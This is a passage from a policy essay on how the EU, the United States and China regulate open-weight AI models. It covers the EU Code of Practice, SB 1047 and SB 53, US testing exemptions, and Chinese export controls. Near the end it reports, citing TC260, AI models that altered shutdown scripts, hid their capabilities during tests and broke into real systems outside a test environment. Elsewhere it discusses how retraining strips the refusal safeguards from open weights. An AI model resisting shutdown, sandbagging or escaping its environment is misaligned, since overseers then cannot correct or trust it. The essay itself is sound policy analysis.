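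This requirement is the most likely to lead companies to keep weights private. In the tests described earlier, no refusal training withstood a full-strength attack, so a company could not honestly rely on it to make a dangerous model acceptable. The company would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even without refusals, or that filtering has removed the dangerous knowledge and an attacker cannot easily restore it. If it could show neither, it could still offer hosted access. Samwald and colleagues list staged access, which can include withholding the weights at first, as an example of a safeguard.

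Other parts of the Code are less demanding for developers of open models. A company's assessments and reports should be as detailed as the risk warrants, and it need not repeat assessments that are still valid. It has to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them. It is also exempt from this duty if the public can already download a more capable model. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk, since a thief would gain little from the weights.

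A company does not have to hire outside evaluators, publish a summary of its safety report or update the report every six months if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different dangers, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences.

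Open developers may find this relief hard to use. A company can choose a competitor's model as the reference only if it has all the information needed to assess that model fully, and the weights alone are not enough. It also has to consider differences in safeguards and in what people can do with each model. An open model that scores the same as a hosted one would therefore have difficulty qualifying, because anyone can retrain it.

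Small firms can write less detailed reports, ask the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these rules) for help with evaluations, and make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee. Few small firms benefit from these allowances, because few can afford to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A typical start-up benefits much more from the one-third rule, which keeps it outside the Code.

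Samwald and colleagues also encourage developers to cooperate with modifiers, and require them to make it easier for modifiers and users to report serious incidents. The developer of an open model needs this help because it cannot see the model in use. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of a power grid, for example, the developer must report it within two days of learning that its model was involved.

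### Whether the benefits of openness count

Under the Code's procedure for accepting a risk, a company judges its model against tiers of capability and may add estimates of the risk, but no step mentions the benefits of publishing the weights or what users would lose without them. The Code also states that it should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. It would therefore give little support to a company that called an otherwise unacceptable risk acceptable because Revolut had saved 90% on its coding bill.

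Some benefits can still count because they reduce the risk itself. The Code lists the balance between attackers and defenders among the factors that affect risk, so a company could argue in its risk estimate that its model will help security teams repair flaws before criminals exploit them. It would need evidence that defenders gain more than attackers, a question Amodei wanted pre-release testing to settle.

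Only the recitals address the losses of lawful users. Samwald and colleagues recognise that developers should find methods that target a danger precisely, for example by reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A vaccine laboratory could cite this passage when asking for a narrower data filter, but it does not oblige a developer to measure what the laboratory loses.

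The Code's approach resembles the earlier proposal for a government ceiling on risk with a cost-benefit test below it, but under the Code each company proposes its own ceiling, so the expected benefits of a release could influence where it sets the tiers. The Code also doesn't require a cost-benefit test below the ceiling. A company could impose an excessive safeguard on every user, or a very expensive one on a few experts, and still comply.

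### How the drafts changed

Open-source advocates won a clear concession in the third draft of the Code, published in March 2025. The documentation form had required developers to have an acceptable-use policy, which tells people what they may do with a model. Osborne reports that, after input from these advocates, developers could answer that they had none. The old requirement would have been awkward for a developer whose licence allows any use, and the evidence on licences suggests that dropping it reduced safety only slightly.

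A larger change came in the Commission's guidelines. Under an earlier draft, described by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a modifier became a provider at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, however large the original model was. A company training the 400-billion-parameter model in the example would have reached that threshold at about 1.25 billion tokens, whereas the final rule allows more than 4,000 times as many. Under the draft, a company with slightly more documents than the one in the example would have had to write a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

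The draft line was a third of the compute at which a model counted as general-purpose, which implies a general-purpose threshold of about 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines raised that threshold to 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission explained that several of the small models it had used to set the earlier figure came from academics and non-profit researchers, and did not represent the models the Act should cover. It made the changes after a month-long public consultation and advice from experts, so they can't be attributed to any single group.

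Both changes removed duties from people who add little systemic risk. None of them weakened the duties for the most capable open models.

### What compliance costs

Neither the guidelines nor the Code estimates what compliance costs, but the Code describes some of the work involved. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. The evaluators should have a doctorate or comparable experience, and outside evaluators need free access to the model. The company writes a report before release and usually updates it every six months for its most capable models. It has to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years.

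Suppose, for illustration, that this work occupies 20 specialists who each cost €200,000 a year. The total is €4 million a year, or 2% of the cost of a model that took €200 million to train. A start-up that modified the same model on a budget of €1 million could not pay it. The EU gives most of the duties to the original developer, which spares such start-ups this cost and avoids the duplicated work described earlier.

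Staff costs may not be the largest burden, however. If a company withholds its weights because it cannot show that its safeguards resist retraining, users cannot download the model, and the company's compliance budget does not include that loss. Twenty business days is also longer than the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, although a company that tests during development need not delay its release by the full twenty days.

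### Why open models keep the safety duties

Open developers reasonably complain that the Code is harder for them to satisfy. A company that hosts its model can use filters and monitoring that its customers pay for, but a company that gives its weights away has neither those safeguards nor that income, so the Code may lead it to stop publishing. Europeans who need to run models on their own machines would then be worse off, while someone planning an attack could download a different model published elsewhere.

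An exemption for open models would let a company avoid testing a dangerous model by publishing its weights, which is the one kind of release it cannot reverse. Deployers could not do the work instead, because their filters do not stop an attacker who has the weights. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP already excludes most of the models that people download. The cassava farmers' model is presumably far below it, and so is nearly anything that runs on a phone.

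The duties to test and report are easy to defend because they cost little compared with training and leave the weights available. The requirement for safeguards that resist retraining is harder to judge. It has almost no effect on a model well below the danger level, but it amounts to a ban on publishing a model well above it. Whether that ban is worthwhile depends on where the company and the AI Office set the danger level, and on whether an equally capable model is already public.

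### Since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models and restrict access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand new safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, which could ruin a small open-source developer. The Commission can reduce a fine if the company has followed the Code.

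The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

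The second set is a warning to open-source developers in particular, because an open licence does not exempt them from publishing the summary. The Commission has not named the recipients of either set, but Arab48 reports that they include Chinese companies. It also notes that a request alone does not establish a breach of the rules.

In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That month the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. The forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs, to represent non-commercial views.

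The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It did not postpone those for providers of general-purpose models, but a provider that offered a model in the EU before 2 August 2025 already had until 2 August 2027 to make that model comply. The later deadline covers DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, but not gpt-oss, which was published three days after the cutoff.

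The later deadline covers a model throughout its life, including further training by the same company. A developer that keeps improving a model it first offered before August 2025 can therefore publish much more capable weights in early 2027 and still have months to comply. People will have downloaded those weights by the time the duties apply.

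## How the United States has weighed restriction against openness

The European Union applies its safety requirements to the most capable models whether or not their weights are public. The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. It has kept that position under two presidents, while open models have become much more capable.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

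In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options for the government: restrict the weights, monitor the models and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness.

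The full report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), credits open weights with bringing smaller organisations into AI research, reducing a few large developers' control of the market and letting users keep their data private. It also describes risks ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to violations of privacy and civil rights. NTIA counted only marginal risks, meaning those that open weights add to the risks from existing technology, because it did not want open models to face stricter rules than other systems that were just as dangerous.

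NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions now or to rule them out in future, so it recommended monitoring. The government would collect evidence through research and perhaps compulsory audits, then evaluate it, partly by measuring how far open models trail closed ones. It could restrict access if the risk grew.

Users would lose nothing while the government gathered evidence. But if the government waited, it could restrict only future models, not those people had already downloaded. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it.

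How much this matters depends on whether a closed or an open model reaches a dangerous ability first. If a closed model does, the government has a few months to act before an open one catches up, but it gets no warning if an open model is first.

In 2026, the ability to build dangerous cyberattacks appeared in a closed model before an open one. In April, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The report does not name the developer, which may well compete with Z.ai. If the developer was right, the U.S. government had about five months' warning before an open model had this ability, but it could not have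 forbidden Z.ai, a Chinese company, to publish the model.

### SB 1047 and other people's changes

California's legislature was less willing to wait, and in August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a covered model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent that harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill excluded harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere, a simple form of the marginal-risk test.

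The developer's duty of care extended to derivatives, including versions that other people had fine-tuned. Someone who modified a model became responsible for the new version only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million modifying it. If a stranger spent $50,000 removing a model's refusals, the original developer still had to have taken reasonable care against the harm that version might cause.

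Open developers objected that, unlike a company that hosts its model, they could not supervise the strangers who used theirs. They were right that the duty would burden them more. But someone who removes a model's refusals in order to commit a crime will not write a safety plan first, so in practice nobody is responsible for the modified version unless the original developer is.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Early drafts seemed to apply this duty to every copy, which would have made open release impossible. In June 2024 Wiener narrowed it to models and derivatives under the developer's control. That removed the threat to open release, but the duty then offered no protection against a dangerous model once its weights were public. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned that people would hesitate to build on a model that someone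 might later switch off.

Wiener added the $10 million threshold in August 2024 to protect start-ups that fine-tune open models. Below that threshold, the bill's duties stayed with the original developer. Other amendments dropped a proposed agency and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

The bill would have affected few open models at first. Meta's largest at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the threshold. The bill could have been severe for later models, because a developer can hardly claim to have taken reasonable care if it relies on the model's refusals, which anyone can remove.

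Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model ran in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on the harm to open developers, so the veto left that argument unsettled.

### What California and New York require instead

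A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill that relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
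| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | Take reasonable care; do not release at an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same as in California |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |

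Neither law exempts open models or gives the state a general power to stop a release. A developer can publish the weights of a dangerous model if it describes its assessment honestly and follows its own framework. The laws therefore place almost no burden on downstream users, and outsiders get a report they can check against the public weights.

The revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it is less suited to open developers than it appears, because revenue is a weak indicator of danger when a company gives its product away. A developer with a frontier model and few paying customers would have only basic duties.

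People who modify open models face less legal risk under California's SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is unclear on whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model must also count the original training. This ambiguity matters little to a start-up, whose revenue is too low for the main duties to apply, but it would matter to a large bank that retrained a frontier-sized open model.

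Congress may override state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, though not their use after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

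### Kimi K3 and the July letter

The federal debate grew much sharper in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model shook investors' confidence in the American lead, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips illegally and of distilling American models.

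That month 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions". According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argued that open models help small companies compete and let outside researchers find flaws, and that restricting them would only move innovation abroad. The signatories accepted that open weights carry risks, but thought prohibition was the wrong response.

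Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* compares open models with the open-source software that runs most of the internet and much of the US military's work. The comparison is fair as a forecast of economic value but weaker on safety. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can publish a fix, and nearly everyone who uses the software wants to install it. But if a model's flaw is that it helps people attack hospitals, the people who want to attack hospitals will keep the old version.

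Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight* says that Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed later, and that most of the letter's supporters had business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI's signature would be consistent with that lobbying if it wanted only its foreign rivals restricted, but the lobbying claim rests on the newspaper's reporting.

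Anthropic declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews for open and closed models alike. One of his arguments, according to the Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report, was that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use publicly available material to spread disease. On this argument, a model can add risk even when its facts are already public, because a beginner may still need help turning them into a working procedure.

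Anthropic also has an interest in this debate, because it sells closed models and loses customers to cheap open ones. But mandatory reviews of both open and closed models would burden Anthropic too, so the proposal is harder to dismiss as self-serving than a ban on open weights would be.

Open models also face an economic objection. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, as calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who value frontier abilities will keep paying for them, and that if they switch, the premium was not worth paying. This reply works for ordinary competition but less well for distillation, because customers may switch to a cheap copy of a model that nobody would have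 built without the revenue from it.

### The exemption of 4 August

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. On 4 August officials described the testing framework to leading AI companies at a closed meeting. Almost everything known about that meeting comes from unnamed sources. The White House had not published the framework by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

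*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the White House's vetting framework covered the best closed American models and exempted open ones. Reports differ on foreign models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies, while The Straits Times says officials also exempted Chinese open models.

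Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American media, reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities should go to the government for testing before release. If so, the framework excludes every open model, wherever it comes from, and the two earlier reports can both be right.

The exemption may not last. Xinhua also reports that open models could face review after a capability breakthrough, and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cites people who said the government might include them later.

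### What the exemption saves

The exemption spares open developers very little, because participation is voluntary and the order gives the government access to a model only in the 30 days before release. If testing delayed a release by all 30 days, the hospital in the earlier example would lose about $215, based on the $50 a week it would gain from a new model.

The exemption also makes no difference to most open models, because a framework for models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities would already leave out any model, open or closed, that was months behind. It matters only when an open model reaches the frontier, which is when testing would be most useful, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

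Supporters of the exemption could argue that the government doesn't need a company's permission to test an open model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai published it, and the British and American institutes did the same with K3. Defenders can learn from these tests what to prepare for, but the results come too late to affect the decision to publish.

The better defense is that the most capable open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to Washington for testing. Testing only American models could burden the weaker competitors and reveal little about the stronger ones. In August, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued more broadly that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of completion, The Straits Times reported.

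His objection applies to detailed rules that name particular benchmarks or safeguards. It is much less convincing against a simple requirement that developers let the government test a frontier model before releasing its weights. Tech Policy Press takes roughly this middle position, calling bans on open models a terrible idea but arguing that developers should have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

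The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, rejects the belief that open models pose a greater risk than equally powerful closed ones. That is reasonable for ordinary uses, since both can give bad advice or write faulty code. But open models pose a greater risk of catastrophic misuse, because only a closed model's developer can add a filter or withdraw access after discovering a mistake.

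### Bills that would require testing

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the bill includes a model's benefits in its definition of acceptable risk. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

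An open developer could therefore count the savings and research that its weights make possible. But this definition applies to the model as a whole rather than to each safeguard, so alone it could excuse a developer from adding cheap ones. Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 million a year and an expected harm of $60 million, and a $5 million safeguard would halve the harm. The safeguard is clearly worthwhile, yet the model already passes without it. A developer might also have to add a safeguard that costs users more than the harm it prevents, to bring a model's total benefits above its total risk.

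The Senate draft would go further. Stan reports that it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking an open-weight model is useful only before its release, so the government would need to test it by then. The government would also need a legal standard for "unsafe", and downstream users would have good reason to ask whether that standard accounted for what they would lose.

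Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, raises the same problem as SB 1047's early drafts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* says the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. It would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, made by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The developer of an open model could switch off its own servers but not other people's copies. No large company could safely publish weights if the duty covered those copies, but an order that excluded them would not stop an attacker who had already downloaded the weights.

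### Measures against Chinese models

According to another New York Times report from the summer, cited by The Decoder, the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a blanket ban. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. American firms must get a licence before exporting to companies on the list. Z.ai was already on it, but this has not stopped Americans from downloading its models.

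By late November the government had taken narrower steps. In October it made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It was also considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters, although it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carried the Reuters report, adds that officials had not punished Chinese AI companies for the alleged copying. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models.

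The two House committees went further in their report of 20 November. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which became so common in rural America that Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be even harder to trace, because a company can modify it, rename it and build it into another product.

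These proposals would do little about the misuse of open weights. The committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting what American agencies may buy would not have kept the model from that attacker.

The proposals address other dangers, such as hidden sabotage and dependence on a supplier that answers to Beijing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. This evidence may justify keeping these models out of power station controls, but it's a weak reason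 to stop a federal contractor from using one to summarise meeting notes.

A broad ban would burden lawful users. The committees themselves found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones at the price and performance companies want. Cursor, a coding company that built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. If it did, it would have to rebuild on another model or pay a closed provider.

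### Who would pay for the alternatives

Several other proposals would leave American weights public and try to reduce the risk or the dependence in some other way.

| Proposal | Who would pay most | Effect on someone planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Everyone who wants a download | Small once a copy leaks |
| Controls on advanced chips | Chinese developers and the companies that sell or rent chips to them | Later access to new Chinese models, if the controls hold |
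| Scheduled American releases after testing | American closed developers | None directly; testing limits what the releases add |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Taxpayers | None directly |

Export controls on weights strike the worst balance between reducing risk and burdening the people who build on the models. A control on foreigners' access requires the developer to know which users are foreign. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

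Those were hosted models with customer accounts, whereas a public download page may collect no information about its visitors. According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models would force developers to check identities, which would destroy open access without preventing misuse by Americans. According to another article there, ending American open releases would move users to Chinese models, not slow China down. This is plausible, since many universities and start-ups need model weights and would use the best they could get.

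Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one, because a company needs thousands of scarce chips to train a frontier model but only an internet connection to publish it. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. On 16 November the US government issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The rules were the most significant federal decision of the autumn for open weights, although their stated purpose is to limit China's ability to train its best models and does not mention open weights.

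Chip controls would also hurt American users of Chinese models if the next Qwen or Kimi arrived later or performed worse. The controls don't distinguish between a model that is good at hacking and one that is good at translation. Their advantage is that they take effect before a model is released and don't depend on anyone's ability to control the spread of its files, but they cannot affect the models that people already have.

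Closed American developers want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Downstream users would get better American models and know roughly when to expect them, which would reduce the uncertainty that DeepSeek's policy creates. The closed developers would lose sales, and they fear that public weights would make their models easier to copy.

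Choosing which models to release would be difficult. They have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models but safe enough to pass the evaluation, and the Manhattan Institute accepts that this range may be narrow. Matching a Chinese model that is already public would add little risk. But if the schedule required each release to beat the latest Chinese model, American developers could end up raising the baseline that everyone else uses to justify the next release. The evaluation would need a fixed limit, and a developer whose model reached it would have to be allowed to miss the deadline without losing the exemption. Otherwise, the developer would have a strong reason to find an evaluator who would pass the model. The government would also have to keep rivals that are allowed to cooperate on security from cooperating on prices.

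The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require much less of companies. It was introduced in the House as H.R. 10152 on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and passed a subcommittee five days later. It would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to American open models and compare those models with foreign adversaries' models on cost, adoption and performance, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The House committees' proposed national initiative would cost more because it would also give open developers public computing power.

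Cheaper American models would help users and reduce their dependence on China, but would not make open weights harder to misuse. The bill would require the department to assess whether foreign adversaries' models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its sponsor describes no such assessment for American open models, and the August framework also exempts them.

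## How Chinese standards and developer frameworks treat open weights

Many of the most capable downloadable models come from Chinese developers, so release rules in China affect what a hospital in Lyon or a start-up in Boston can install. The US government can keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, but it can't decide whether Moonshot AI or Z.ai publishes another model.

HK01's *全球下載量破百億* (2026) reports that nearly 200 founders of American start-ups warned their government in July 2026 that a ban on Chinese open models would seriously harm the next generation of American companies. The article is a commentary from a social media account of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. It also claims more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open models. This is about five times what Lambert and Brand counted in March 2026 for all the leading open models on Hugging Face, so it presumably includes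 other platforms.

Chinese developers may not keep releasing open weights. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, does not settle whether China's openness is a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity, including the shortage of advanced chips. Companies that publish weights because they are behind may stop when they catch up, regardless of safety rules.

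### What binds a developer in China

China's binding rules have mainly covered services that companies offer to the public inside the country. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Approval has since become more like registration, but companies must still run a battery of tests and submit the results. Most of the tests concern content, such as answers on political subjects, so passing them reveals little about whether the model's weights could help someone attack a power grid.

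Newer rules deal with agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a policy from May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Neither the policy nor the standard gives a developer control over agents that other people run from downloaded weights.

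On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. A company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top 10 on a measure such as performance or use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four recent Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, but none that reaches the compute threshold.

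In a statement reproduced by IT Home (2026), China's commerce ministry promised that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get export licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. It said the controls would not cover technology that is already public or access through an API. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

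Only a temporary duty to register exports is in force. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that the duty covers licensing a model's weights for use abroad. It is less clear whether a company must register before it posts weights for anyone to download. ChinaTalk thinks a question on the registration form about exports without a contract may refer to open-sourcing. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is unsettled which activities companies must register.

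If the final rules keep the automatic licences, downstream users will lose very little time, but the licences will do little to stop a dangerous release. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final, so the proposal could temporarily increase risk. Size is also a poor measure of danger. No Z.ai model has 2 trillion parameters, yet Anthropic, a competitor, found that GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

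The licences may not stay automatic. Sheehan expects Beijing to restrict open models if they become able to carry out serious cyberattacks or make it easier to design new viruses, according to United Daily News' *陸開源AI拓展海外市場* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. The thresholds would also cover more models over time. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) warns Indian businesses of uncertainty over future releases. They face that uncertainty even if China never refuses a licence.

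### What TC260 advises

Chinese guidance on published weights comes mainly from TC260, the country's standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework, prepared under the guidance of the national cyberspace regulator, on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 lists the weaknesses of closed and open models side by side without ranking either kind as safer. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone. Outsiders have trouble auditing them, users cannot adjust them, and they may respond wrongly to the situation. With an open model, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can update every copy. Hugging Face's blocked attack logs are an example of the problems with closed models, and the stripped versions of gpt-oss are an example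 of the problems with open ones.

According to Tse and colleagues' summary, it advises developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell people who download a model about the risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. They attribute this advice to version 2.0 but cite version 3.0. A lawful deployer would lose almost nothing by following the advice, but it would do little to stop an attacker, for the same reasons that licence terms do little.

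Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework already showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. That version also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The largest change in version 3.0 concerns agents, which now have a separate risk category and an appendix on managing them. TC260 also describes models that altered shutdown scripts, hid their capabilities during tests and broke into real systems outside a test environment.

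TC260 wants further work on shared rules for catastrophic risks, but it calls innovation the first priority. Its framework is voluntary guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Chinese companies may therefore treat it as more than optional advice.

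### Why open weights get a lower threshold

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is much more specific about releases. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four factors together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee it there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with as much money and skill as the developer.
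- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards, including after a well-resourced attacker has retrained it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well people can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more danger than society can absorb.

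Tse and colleagues set a lower capability threshold for open weights because the developer cannot screen requests or choose who gets the model, and one professional team can remove its safeguards for everyone else. The ability to write a particular computer virus might therefore be acceptable in a hosted model but not in an open one.

How much testing a model needs also depends on how it compares with the best closed models. Developers should give a model that exceeds them the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests and industry self-governance.

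The lighter tests for weaker models are hard to reconcile with the lower threshold, increasingly so as the frontier advances. A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous once someone retrains it, and a simplified test might not reveal that danger.

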